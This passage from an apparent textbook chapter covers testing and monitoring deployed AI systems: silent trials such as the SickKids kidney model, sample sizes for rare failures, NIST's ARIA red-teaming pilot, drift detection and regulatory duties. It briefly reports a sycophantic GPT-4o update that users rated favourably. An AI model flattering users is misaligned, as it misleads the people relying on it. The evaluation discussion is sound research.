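Developers can spoil a test set by using it too often, however they split the data. Suppose a team compares 20 models on the same 1,000 cases, each with a true accuracy of 90%. The standard error of each model's score is about 0.95 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 91.8% by luck alone. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect would be smaller. McGregor and Hostetler recommend that a separate team hold the test data and not tell the developers how it was collected.

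The next step is external validation. Duke tests its models on more recent patients where possible, and on patients from its community hospitals, who probably differ from those at its specialised main hospital. However, both tests still use stored records, which someone has already extracted, converted and cleaned.

### A silent trial in Toronto

A silent trial runs a system on live inputs while nobody sees or acts on its outputs. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. It tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Many cases clear up on their own, but some need surgery for an obstruction, and finding out which can involve repeated scans, radioactive tracers and catheters. The model was meant to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery.

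The development data contained 1,643 kidney images or sets of images from 294 patients. On a random 20% of this data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new patients and hid its predictions from the clinicians. On 523 kidney observations from 150 patients, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 0% because the model flagged every kidney.

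The new patients were younger than the old ones, averaging 35 weeks compared with 61, and a larger share of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side. These differences seemed to explain the failure, but when Kwong and colleagues gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, the AUROC rose only to 0.51.

The main cause was the file format. The original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, some processed and some not. Running the new images through the same cropping and normalisation steps did not help. When the researchers also saved the results as JPEG files and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side. JPEG compression slightly alters an image, and the model had presumably learned to rely on those changes.

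No split of the original data would have exposed this fault, because all the files were in the same format. An external test might also have missed it if the other hospital had supplied JPEG files. The fault was in the connection between the model and the clinic's live images, and the researchers found it only when they used that connection.

By then, the researchers had used the first trial's data to find the fix, so 0.85 was no longer an independent result. They retrained the model on both datasets and ran a second silent trial, with 711 kidney observations from 202 patients. The AUROC was 0.91, sensitivity was 97% and specificity was 54%. Only 75 of the 711 observations showed obstruction, so the model would have raised about 73 correct alarms and 293 false ones, a PPV of 20%. That may be acceptable for a tool designed to avoid missing children who need surgery, but doctors could not decide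 to operate based on an alarm alone.

A later model by the same lead developer, Lauren Erdman, was more than 90% accurate at several North American hospitals, according to *AI Tool Transforms Hydronephrosis Diagnosis* (Cincinnati Children's, 2024). Accuracy can be misleading for this condition, because a model that never predicted surgery would have been right about 89% of the time in the second silent trial.

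### What other silent trials have caught

Most published silent trials have found smaller drops. *DEPLOYR* describes 12 models that made predictions about laboratory tests. The models' AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower on live data than on stored data. One suspected reason is that some fields in the stored records were not available when the live system made its predictions, which the hospital's data warehouse did not show.

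A silent trial can also show that the mix of cases has changed. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports that 10.1% of 375 live chest X-rays in May and June 2020 came from patients who deteriorated within 96 hours, compared with 20.3% in the stored test set. For an alarm with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, that change alone would lower the positive predictive value from about 70% to 50%.

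Newer systems built on language models have similar problems. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. In a three-month silent run in 2025, the system performed worse than it had on stored notes. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of cases. Its grading of side effects matched that of human reviewers in 62% of 884 notes.

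*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends that a silent run measure missing data, delays and the number of alerts as well as accuracy. A silent run can't establish whether staff would make better decisions if they saw the output. The model may also influence clinicians during the run. Mandy Rickard, a SickKids clinician and one of Kwong's co-authors, learned to anticipate the hydronephrosis model's answers during its silent phase. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* reports that the share of children with hydronephrosis whom she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58% over three years. The research team attributes this directly to her exposure to the model. Other causes are possible, since the account covers one clinician and mentions no comparison group, but anyone who runs a silent trial should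 keep the outputs from clinicians who are treating the patients.

Hospitals have no agreed way to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a later review, describes the methods as variable and not yet standardised. An international group, Project CANAIRI, is writing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI in medicine, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

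### How many inputs a clean test needs

A developer often wants to claim that a serious failure is very rare. Suppose the system fails on a share $p$ of inputs, and the developer tests it on $n$ independent ones. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

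If 300 inputs produce no failures, the developer can exclude a failure rate above about 1%. Excluding a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 inputs. A clinic that screens 100 patients a day would need 300 days to collect them, and someone would have to check every result.

A single failure invalidates the claim because it raises the upper bound to about $4.7/n$. The developer would then need about 47,000 inputs in total, with no second failure. Even a system ten times safer than required, failing once in 100,000 inputs, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. Developers should therefore choose the sample size in advance and allow for a few failures.

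Small subgroups have the same problem. Kwong and colleagues report 100% sensitivity for girls in their second silent trial, but the trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls. With no misses in six cases, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 39% (using the exact formula, since $3/n$ is accurate only for large $n$). The researchers say their subgroup results support the model's overall safety, but the data provide little evidence of its safety for girls.

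### Inputs from the same place

The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, and inputs from one hospital seldom are. They share scanners, staff, software and patients, so if the system works on one image it will probably work on the next. Within-site correlation, $\rho$, measures how much more alike two results from the same site are than two results from different sites. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if they are always identical. With $n$ inputs spread evenly over sites that supply $m$ each, the effective sample size is

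$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 30,000 images from three hospitals, $m$ is 10,000. With a correlation of only 0.01,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{30{,}000}{1+9{,}999\times0.01}\approx297.$$

The 30,000 images carry about as much information as 300 independent ones. If the system makes no mistakes on them, the developer can exclude a failure rate above about 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. More images from the same hospitals would barely help, because the effective size can never exceed $3/0.01=300$. (The denominator is the same kind of correction as the $D$ in the Kenyan trial's sample-size formula.)

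Even a small correlation between failures at the same site can make a large test misleading. Suppose one hospital in every hundred saves images in a format that makes the system fail on 1% of them, and the system never fails anywhere else. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the within-site correlation is about 0.01. If a developer picks three hospitals at random, there is a 97% chance that none of them uses that format, in which case even 30,000 images from them will produce no failures. The developer would need about 300 hospitals to have a 95% chance of including at least one that uses it.

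Adding hospitals is therefore much more efficient than adding images from the same hospitals. With 100 images from each of 600 hospitals, the effective sample size is about 30,000. Few developers have access to 600 hospitals, so most can't justify claiming a rate as low as 1 in 10,000 before release. They also won't know in advance how correlated images from the same hospital are, and three hospitals are too few to estimate this well. The same reasoning applies to repeated images of one patient, repeated messages from one user, and photographs from one farm.

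Even a perfectly spread sample supports a claim only about the distribution it came from. Thirty thousand tests without a failure in the dry season do not set an upper limit on the failure rate in the rainy season. A new scanner can also change the distribution, and the National Academies warn that even an update to a sensor's software can do so. If the developer updates the model, the old results apply to a version that is no longer in use.

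### Release in stages

McGregor and Hostetler describe a "data paradox" in which developers need data from real use to show that a system is ready for release, but the obvious way to get that data is to release the system. They recommend starting with realistic substitutes for field data, such as the speech Google collected through a telephone answering service it ran from 2007 to 2010, mainly to develop transcription software. They then recommend releasing the system for a narrow use and widening that use as field data accumulates. In their fictional example, a company wants to sell a device in 30 countries but has data from only one, so it sells the device there and runs pilots in the other 29.

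A testing stage can also limit how much a system's output affects people. According to a trial registration reproduced by Syfrah, in the next test of the SickKids model, a clinician will draft a treatment plan before seeing the model's prediction. The clinician may then revise the plan before discussing it with a senior colleague, who makes the final decision without knowing whether the AI changed anything. This design lets the researchers measure how the model influences the draft.

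For a popular online service, even a small stage includes many people. When ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, 1% of them would have been 5 million. A stage of 50,000 randomly chosen users would have supplied more than 30,000 conversations from many different people and exposed far fewer users to any fault. A large stage doesn't make up for measuring the wrong thing. In the A/B test of the GPT-4o update, for example, users approved of a sycophantic model. Before each stage, developers need to decide which faults they will count and how many would make them stop.

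### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining several kinds of chatbot test in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each application attempted one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips.

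The tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that withholding a plot twist stands in for withholding dangerous information, such as details of biological materials. This lets NIST test the behaviour safely and reuse the task. The results may not transfer, however, since a developer may train a model much harder to refuse questions about weapons than to avoid revealing the end of a series.

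The pilot tested each application at three levels:

- In model testing, NIST sent scripted prompts to check that the application could do what its developer claimed. The script had three prompts for television, eight for meals and five for travel.
- In red teaming, people deliberately tried to make the application break its rules. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did, according to Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*.
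- In field testing, people asked their own questions within each task and then completed a questionnaire.

Field testers were still told, for example, to imagine they wanted to plan a meal. In their plan, Schwartz and colleagues call this setting "quasi-real world conditions". The results therefore fall between laboratory and field data, much like those of the Oxford trial, in which healthy participants acted out medical scenarios.

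NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, based on expert labels and users' answers. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application does not work properly.

| Level | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

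Scripted prompts made the travel planner and the television guide look less risky than field testing did, but made the meal planner look much riskier, so a developer could not have predicted the results with people by applying a standard correction to the scripted scores.

In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed faults that the expert annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or the script may not resemble what people ask. The detailed scores suggest that the first is not the main reason, because annotators also judged the field conversations and scored the application's basic functionality at 1.88 there, compared with 9.00 in model testing. The script was also rather strange, with one prompt asking for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

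Users and annotators also seemed to disagree about the television guide, but they were answering different questions. The typical field tester strongly disagreed that the guide had revealed spoilers, which gave a risk score of 0, while annotators gave the field conversations 3.26 for breaking the rules. Annotators also counted it as a violation if the guide withheld information it should have given, which users weren't asked about. Viewers who haven't seen an episode may also fail to recognise a spoiler.

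These scores come from a small pilot. Greenberg and colleagues used answers from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, along with annotations of 196 sessions. They calculated no margins of error, and they warn against using the scores to rank models. The overall risk score for each application was the highest of its three levels, so the meal planner's 6.30 came entirely from a short script. In 111 of the pilot's 964 risk assessments, annotators could not tell whether the application had broken a rule.

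The pilot is more useful as a test of the method than as evidence about the applications. On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation but reports no new results. NIST has also drafted TEVV-Athlon, a more general four-stage method for designing evaluations, with a 6 October deadline for public comments (NIST, 2026).

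### Official duties

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data behind high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Developers must have suitable practices for managing data, including how they collected it and where it came from, and they must check it for biases and gaps. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

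These duties closely match the first two steps of the test sequence. Article 9 also requires testing before release, against measures and thresholds the developer set in advance. Neither article sets a minimum number of sites or requires a silent trial, so much will depend on how regulators interpret "sufficiently representative". The EU postponed the duties in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

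In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI systems as medical devices. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA asks developers to report results by subgroup and to explain how they collected their data, how well it represents the intended patients, and how they kept test data independent of development data. These are recommendations, so a developer may use another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA's rules may also apply to a silent trial. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that a US ethics board must decide whether a system in silent evaluation counts as a medical device, a classification that brings additional oversight.

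### Cost, delay and exposure

Developers can object that field testing is slow and expensive, and that it exposes people to an unproven system. *AI as an intervention* acknowledges that testing on new patients is expensive, especially in randomised trials. Checking 30,000 outputs at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours. The final results of the Swedish mammography trial came almost five years after it began. If a system is good, patients who could have benefited from it go without it during the delay.

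Exposure is much less of a concern in a silent trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system that ran in Britain's National Health Service while its outputs were hidden from radiologists and clinicians. The system could not delay anyone's care or mislead a doctor, and local managers could approve the work as a service evaluation. A hidden system may still detect a cancer that the radiologist missed, which raises an ethical problem. Researchers can reduce this by promptly reviewing serious disagreements, though the trial is then no longer entirely silent.

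If SickKids had installed its first model without a silent trial, the first patients would have been the test subjects, with no plan to detect the failure. The silent trial took about five months and found that the model flagged every kidney, though a few weeks might have been enough to notice that. Testers can find large, obvious faults with few inputs, but they need tens of thousands to show that failures are very rare. A hospital can therefore begin with a short silent run and continue only as long as the remaining risk justifies it.

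Silent testing is more limited for chatbots and agents. Developers can silently test a chatbot only one reply at a time, and they can't silently test an agent's actions when it changes files or sends messages. They can replay or simulate some of this work, but at some point real people have to use the system. Developers can reduce the risk by starting with volunteers who know it is a test, giving the agent access only to copies of files, and requiring a person to approve any action that is hard to reverse.

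A developer may not be able to afford a test large enough to detect rare but severe failures before release. If it sees no failures at three pilot hospitals, it can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. If that rate is too high for the harm involved, the developer's choice is to keep a human check on every output or not release the system for that use.

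## Monitoring a system after release

If a system passes testing at three hospitals, that gives little assurance that it will work at a fourth, or at the same three after they replace their scanners. After release, developers and users can monitor four kinds of signal to detect such changes.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Covariate shift, label shift that alters the mix of inputs, broken data feeds | Pure concept shift |
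| Outputs, such as the alarm rate | Label shift, some covariate shift, broken data feeds | Mistakes that leave the mix of answers unchanged |
| Delayed outcomes | All three kinds of shift, including concept shift | Recent changes, and cases whose outcome nobody learns |
| Complaints, overrides and incidents | Conspicuous failures and unexpected uses | Failures that nobody notices, and the error rate |

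Outcomes are the most informative signal, but they usually take the longest to arrive. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain that default usually means three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, so a bank may wait a year to check its model's predictions. Hospitals sometimes have a faster substitute. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies suggest comparing a tool's answers with radiologists' final reports. However, if the radiologists saw the tool's answers before writing their reports, some of the agreement may be due to the tool's influence.

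Complaints can arrive within hours, but only about failures that someone has noticed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that people report few adverse events for medical devices, so hospitals probably can't rely on such reports. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning people discovered them weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This evidence is weak because one independent researcher compiled the list and counts the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software as AI. A public list also can't include failures that nobody has discovered.

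### The population stability index

Most monitoring tools therefore start with the inputs and look for drift, which is distribution shift that develops over time after release. Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share in the development data, $e_i$, with its current share, $a_i$:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

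The index is zero when all the shares match and positive otherwise. For the camera whose images went from 95% daytime and 5% night to 60% and 40%, it is

$$(0.60-0.95)\ln\frac{0.60}{0.95}+(0.40-0.05)\ln\frac{0.40}{0.05}\approx0.16+0.73=0.89.$$

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major shift, so 0.89 would set off an alarm. The alarm would be justified in the original example, because the classifier's error had risen from 2.9% to 9.2%. But if a better classifier mislabeled 2% of images both by day and by night, the same change in the mix of day and night images would produce the same PSI of 0.89, and the error would stay at 2%.

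The index can also miss a serious failure. When the health service lowered its threshold for hypertension, the model's error rose from 0% to 15% while the blood pressure readings stayed the same. The PSI would be zero for both the readings and the model's answers. Even with a covariate shift, the index detects only changes in how the data is distributed among the groups the analyst chose. If the camera's operator groups images by day of the week, the index won't detect a shift from day to night.

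Summaries can hide changes too. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two customer attributes that shift at once, one raising the predicted risk of default and the other lowering it. The average prediction may barely move, so a bank that watches only the average would wrongly conclude that its customers have not changed.

### False alarms

A small sample differs from the development data by chance, even when nothing has changed. If the development data is large, a PSI with $k$ groups then averages roughly $(k-1)/m$ for $m$ new cases. With ten groups, this average is about 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200.

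In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how often this causes false alarms. The experiment simulated 30 days of monitoring on 14 features from a public income dataset. Each day's cases came from the same distribution as the reference data, so every alarm was false. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150 and on fewer than two with 200. The result for 100 cases is higher than expected from the rough formula, possibly because some features have rare values that are often missing from a small batch.

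Other detectors raised false alarms on less than one day in 30 at most sample sizes, but some of them raised few alarms because they were insensitive. Singh also shifted the ages in the data by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected up to 90% of the days with drift. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, detected almost none with its default settings. Anyone installing a detector should therefore test whether it detects a deliberate shift of the size they care about.

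Monitoring more features produces more false alarms. If a team tests 14 independent features each day at the usual 5% level, the daily chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{14}$, or about 51%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Singh concludes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show the same counts with and without it, so the experiment is poor evidence of the correction's effect.

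Large samples cause the opposite problem, because a significance test on a million customers will detect differences too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the change instead. That helps, but the size of a change doesn't reliably indicate whether it is harmful.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled field data. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. The confidence method of Garg and colleagues sets a threshold on the model's confidence using development data, and assumes that the share of field cases below that threshold roughly matches the model's error rate in the field.

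Another approach is to compare several models. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that researchers often use disagreement between models to monitor how well they generalise. Suppose two classifiers choose between the same two answers and disagree on 15% of field cases. One of them must be wrong each time, so their average error is at least 7.5%. Agreement is much less informative, because two models that learned the same shortcut can agree on every case while making the same errors.

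*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a method assumes the wrong cause for a change in the data. It uses a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. In one simulation, users listened less, which does make them more likely to cancel. In another, a failed table join caused the software to record zero activity for a random half of the users, whose habits had not changed. A third simulation combined the two.

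The researchers then estimated the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches each new record to an old one and assumes that the outcome stayed the same. As a baseline, they assumed that the score had not changed.

| Simulated change | Error of baseline | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
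|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption held and did worse than the baseline when it didn't. When both changes occurred at once, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best of the three estimates. The faults were simulated in one application, but the results show why a team should know what has changed before installing an accuracy estimator.

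Labelling even a small random sample can correct such an estimate. Suppose a second model judges 10,000 outputs and marks 4% as wrong. Staff check a random 500 and find that 9% are wrong, while the second model had marked only 5% of those 500 as wrong. Adding the four-point difference to the original 4% gives an estimate of 8%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It remains valid when the second model is poor, though the estimate is noisier.

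*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method designed to raise an alarm only when a shift has degraded performance too far, while controlling the false alarm rate. Detecting concept shift still requires labels for data from after release, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes as slow and expensive to collect.

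### Software faults that resemble drift

The failed join is an example of training-serving skew, a common fault in which a model's inputs are calculated differently in training and in the live product. Developers often use a separate program for each. The training program might replace a missing blood test with the average value, while the live program replaces it with zero. The hydronephrosis model at SickKids failed for a similar reason, when its images arrived in a different file format.

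On a dashboard, such a fault looks like a change in the patients or customers. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example from lending, where a scorecard treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign. Every customer gains an enquiry and many now look riskier, though none has become less likely to repay. The researchers point out that a stability metric cannot distinguish this from a real change in the customers.

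The two causes need different responses. If customers have changed, retraining may help. If the software is at fault, retraining fits the model to faulty data, and the model may then fail when someone repairs the software.

Engineers can often use logged inputs to check whether the live system prepares data differently from the software used in training. The live system saves the values the model received, along with the time, the model version and the answer. Engineers later run the program that prepared the training data on the raw records for the same cases and compare the two sets of values. Because the cases are identical, any difference must come from the software or from changes to the raw records. If the patient's age matches in all of 1,000 cases but the blood test differs in 300, the engineers can start by investigating how the blood test was processed and recorded.

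The comparison requires a copy of the raw records as they stood when the model made its prediction, since hospitals add and correct entries later. The comparison also won't reveal a fault that affects both programs, such as a badly calibrated sensor. Leest and colleagues recommend recording faults as they happen, for example by marking each row where a join failed. They then reproduce the fault on old labelled data to measure how much it reduces the model's performance. In their experiments, treating software faults and population changes separately generally improved the estimates. This separation could also help a team decide which repair is most urgent.

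### When an alert changes the outcome

Even a complete record of outcomes can be misleading if people act on the system's predictions. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment, and misses ten others who deteriorate. Its positive predictive value is 40% and its sensitivity is 80%.

Now suppose that doctors treat everyone the model flags and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations. The records will then contain 10 correct alerts, 90 false ones and 10 missed cases. PPV appears to be 10% and sensitivity 50%, although the model is as good as before. The model looks worse as its alerts prevent more harm. This may affect studies of live sepsis alerts, but in those studies an alert can also prompt the orders that count as evidence of sepsis, which makes the model look better.

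Retraining on these records could be dangerous, because a new model may learn that patients like these rarely deteriorate and fail to flag them. If doctors then stop giving the extra treatment, more of these patients will deteriorate.

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this general problem the name performative prediction. Write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises while a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. Repeated retraining chooses each new model to fit the data that the last one produced:

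$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on a case $z$. They proved that this process settles down if the data responds weakly enough to a change of model and the loss function is sufficiently well behaved. If the response is strong, the process can swing back and forth, with one model flagging a group of patients and the next ignoring it. Settling down is also no guarantee of quality. A stable model is the best fit to the data that it helps to create, and a different model might lead to better outcomes.

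In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain that monitoring only patients who received no extra treatment biases overall measures such as AUROC, because most of these patients had a low predicted risk. They propose comparing outcomes over time among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. For example, if 20% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% used to deteriorate and 30% do now, the relationship between predicted and actual risk has changed.

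This comparison is valid if doctors' decisions to treat depend only on the prediction and other recorded information, or if any difference between treated and untreated patients stays constant. Suppose doctors treat patients who look pale. Untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% might then deteriorate only 15% of the time, but a rise in risk will still be detectable as long as the five-point gap persists. If doctors start to notice other symptoms, the gap may change and cause a false alarm. In simulations, Feng and colleagues also examined how too much trust in a model can delay detection. When doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags, few untreated high-risk patients are left for the comparison.

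### Withheld alerts and random review

A hospital can avoid these assumptions by withholding some alerts at random. If it withholds 50 of 1,000 alerts and 20 of those 50 patients deteriorate, the PPV without treatment is about 40%. If 95 of the other 950 patients (10%) deteriorate, the alerts and the treatment they prompt reduce the risk by about 30 percentage points. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) also recommends comparing outcomes between groups, because ordinary accuracy measures do not show whether alerts prevent harm.

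About 15 of those 50 patients deteriorate because their alerts were withheld. An ethics board may accept that risk before anyone knows whether an alert helps, as it would in a randomised trial. Once there is good evidence that the alerts prevent serious harm, withholding them is hard to defend. A hospital could withhold only alerts close to the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, but it would then learn little about the patients at highest risk.

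Random review is easier to justify because it adds care. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report on a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has called normal. Otherwise, nobody would routinely check those X-rays for missed disease. The sample has to be fairly large. If the AI misses something important in one of every 500 such X-rays, a review of 300 has only a 45% chance of including a miss.

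Rereading an existing X-ray requires no new procedure on the patient, but obtaining some labels requires a risky one. A hospital can't send randomly chosen people with clean ECGs for cardiac catheterisation just to monitor a model. It could instead track whether they later have heart attacks, which is slower and measures a somewhat different outcome.

### NIST AI 800-4

In March 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a survey of these difficulties, numbered NIST AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops that the center held in April and May 2025. The attendance figures for the workshops add up to 216, although the document also gives a total of more than 250. It sorts monitoring into six categories:

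| Category | Question | A difficulty that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift, and finding reliable labels |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Too little research on feedback between people and AI |
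| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Complex and changing policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Defining measures of benefit |

The document separates gaps (neglected areas) from barriers (known obstacles) and lists drift as a barrier. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how monitoring for drift should change when a team acts quickly on what it finds.

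It lists information sharing as a gap. A company that develops a model may not know how people use it unless the businesses that build products on it share that information. Those businesses may be unable to share logs that contain personal data. People who discover a fault often don't know where to report it, and one participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

Human feedback is another gap. A team needs to know how a system changes its users' behaviour as well as what they think of it. Pop-up surveys are a poor source, since workshop participants expected most people to ignore them and unhappy users to answer. Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of excerpts from the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers have neglected the subject.

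The survey describes the views of people in the field and does not test any method. It is good evidence that practitioners lack agreed standards, but it can't establish which monitoring practices work.

### Records kept for another purpose

Companies also produce records because regulators require them. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such records often can't support comparisons between systems. Their main example is the disengagement report, in which companies testing self-driving cars in California recorded how often the automated driving was interrupted and how far the cars had driven.

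A company that tests on quiet suburban roads may have fewer disengagements than one that tests downtown, even if its software is worse. A cautious company may also have more disengagements because it tells its drivers to take over early. California's motor vehicle department describes the disengagement reports as records of each company's activity, and did not design them to rank companies.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes, but the reports do not adjust for how far the cars drive. If one company reports 40 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports 10 in 1 million, the first has four times as many crashes but a 60% lower rate. Several reports may also describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others.

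Crash rates need a fair basis for comparison. Lin and colleagues cite a study of 7.14 million miles of Waymo driving without a human driver, which compared the crash rate with benchmarks for human drivers. They consider this comparison stronger evidence than raw counts, provided the roads and conditions match. The study depended on data from Waymo, which has an interest in the result, so Lin and colleagues recommend transparent methods and independent replication.

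The paper proposes an "evaluation contract", which states before the analysis what claim the data should support, how much the system was used, under which conditions, and who recorded the events. The paper presents an argument and no new measurements, so it doesn't show how often people misuse such records. The same caution applies to a hospital's incident reports. They are useful for finding dangerous faults, but a hospital may have more reports only because its staff report more.

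### Duties after release

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up and document a process for monitoring it, in proportion to the risks. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. The technical documentation must include a monitoring plan.

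The article does not require a particular drift statistic, a set number of labels or random review, so providers could monitor with quite different levels of rigour and still comply. It covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main duties that apply to them.

On 30 September 2025, the US FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in actual use. The request covered methods for detecting drift, sources of data, the influence of users, and what should trigger a new assessment. It created no new duties. A pilot called TEMPO, which opened to applicants in January 2026, may let selected makers of digital health devices offer them without the usual authorisation while they collect and report real-world performance data. This could produce useful field data, but it also exposes patients to devices that the agency has not fully reviewed.

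### Retraining and fresh tests

Field data often includes cases that the development data lacked, such as images from new scanners or patients with new diseases, so retraining on it can restore accuracy. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. A monitoring system that used no labels detected shifts in patients' demographics, sources of admission and laboratory tests. Updating the model when the system detected drift improved performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* reports the improvement as 0.44 in AUROC over a model that was never updated. A gain that large would take a model from chance to an almost perfect ranking, so the figure may be in different units.

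Feng and colleagues found a similar benefit with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Their monitor raised an alarm during the pandemic about the version that was not retrained, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

An update can also make a system worse. According to *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, Roschewitz and colleagues showed that confusing covariate shift with a change in how common a disease is can lead to a recalibration that worsens a model's calibration. Field labels may be missing for cases the system never flagged, or they may reward the wrong behaviour, as users' ratings did with GPT-4o. A model retrained mostly on pandemic patients may do badly when the pandemic ends.

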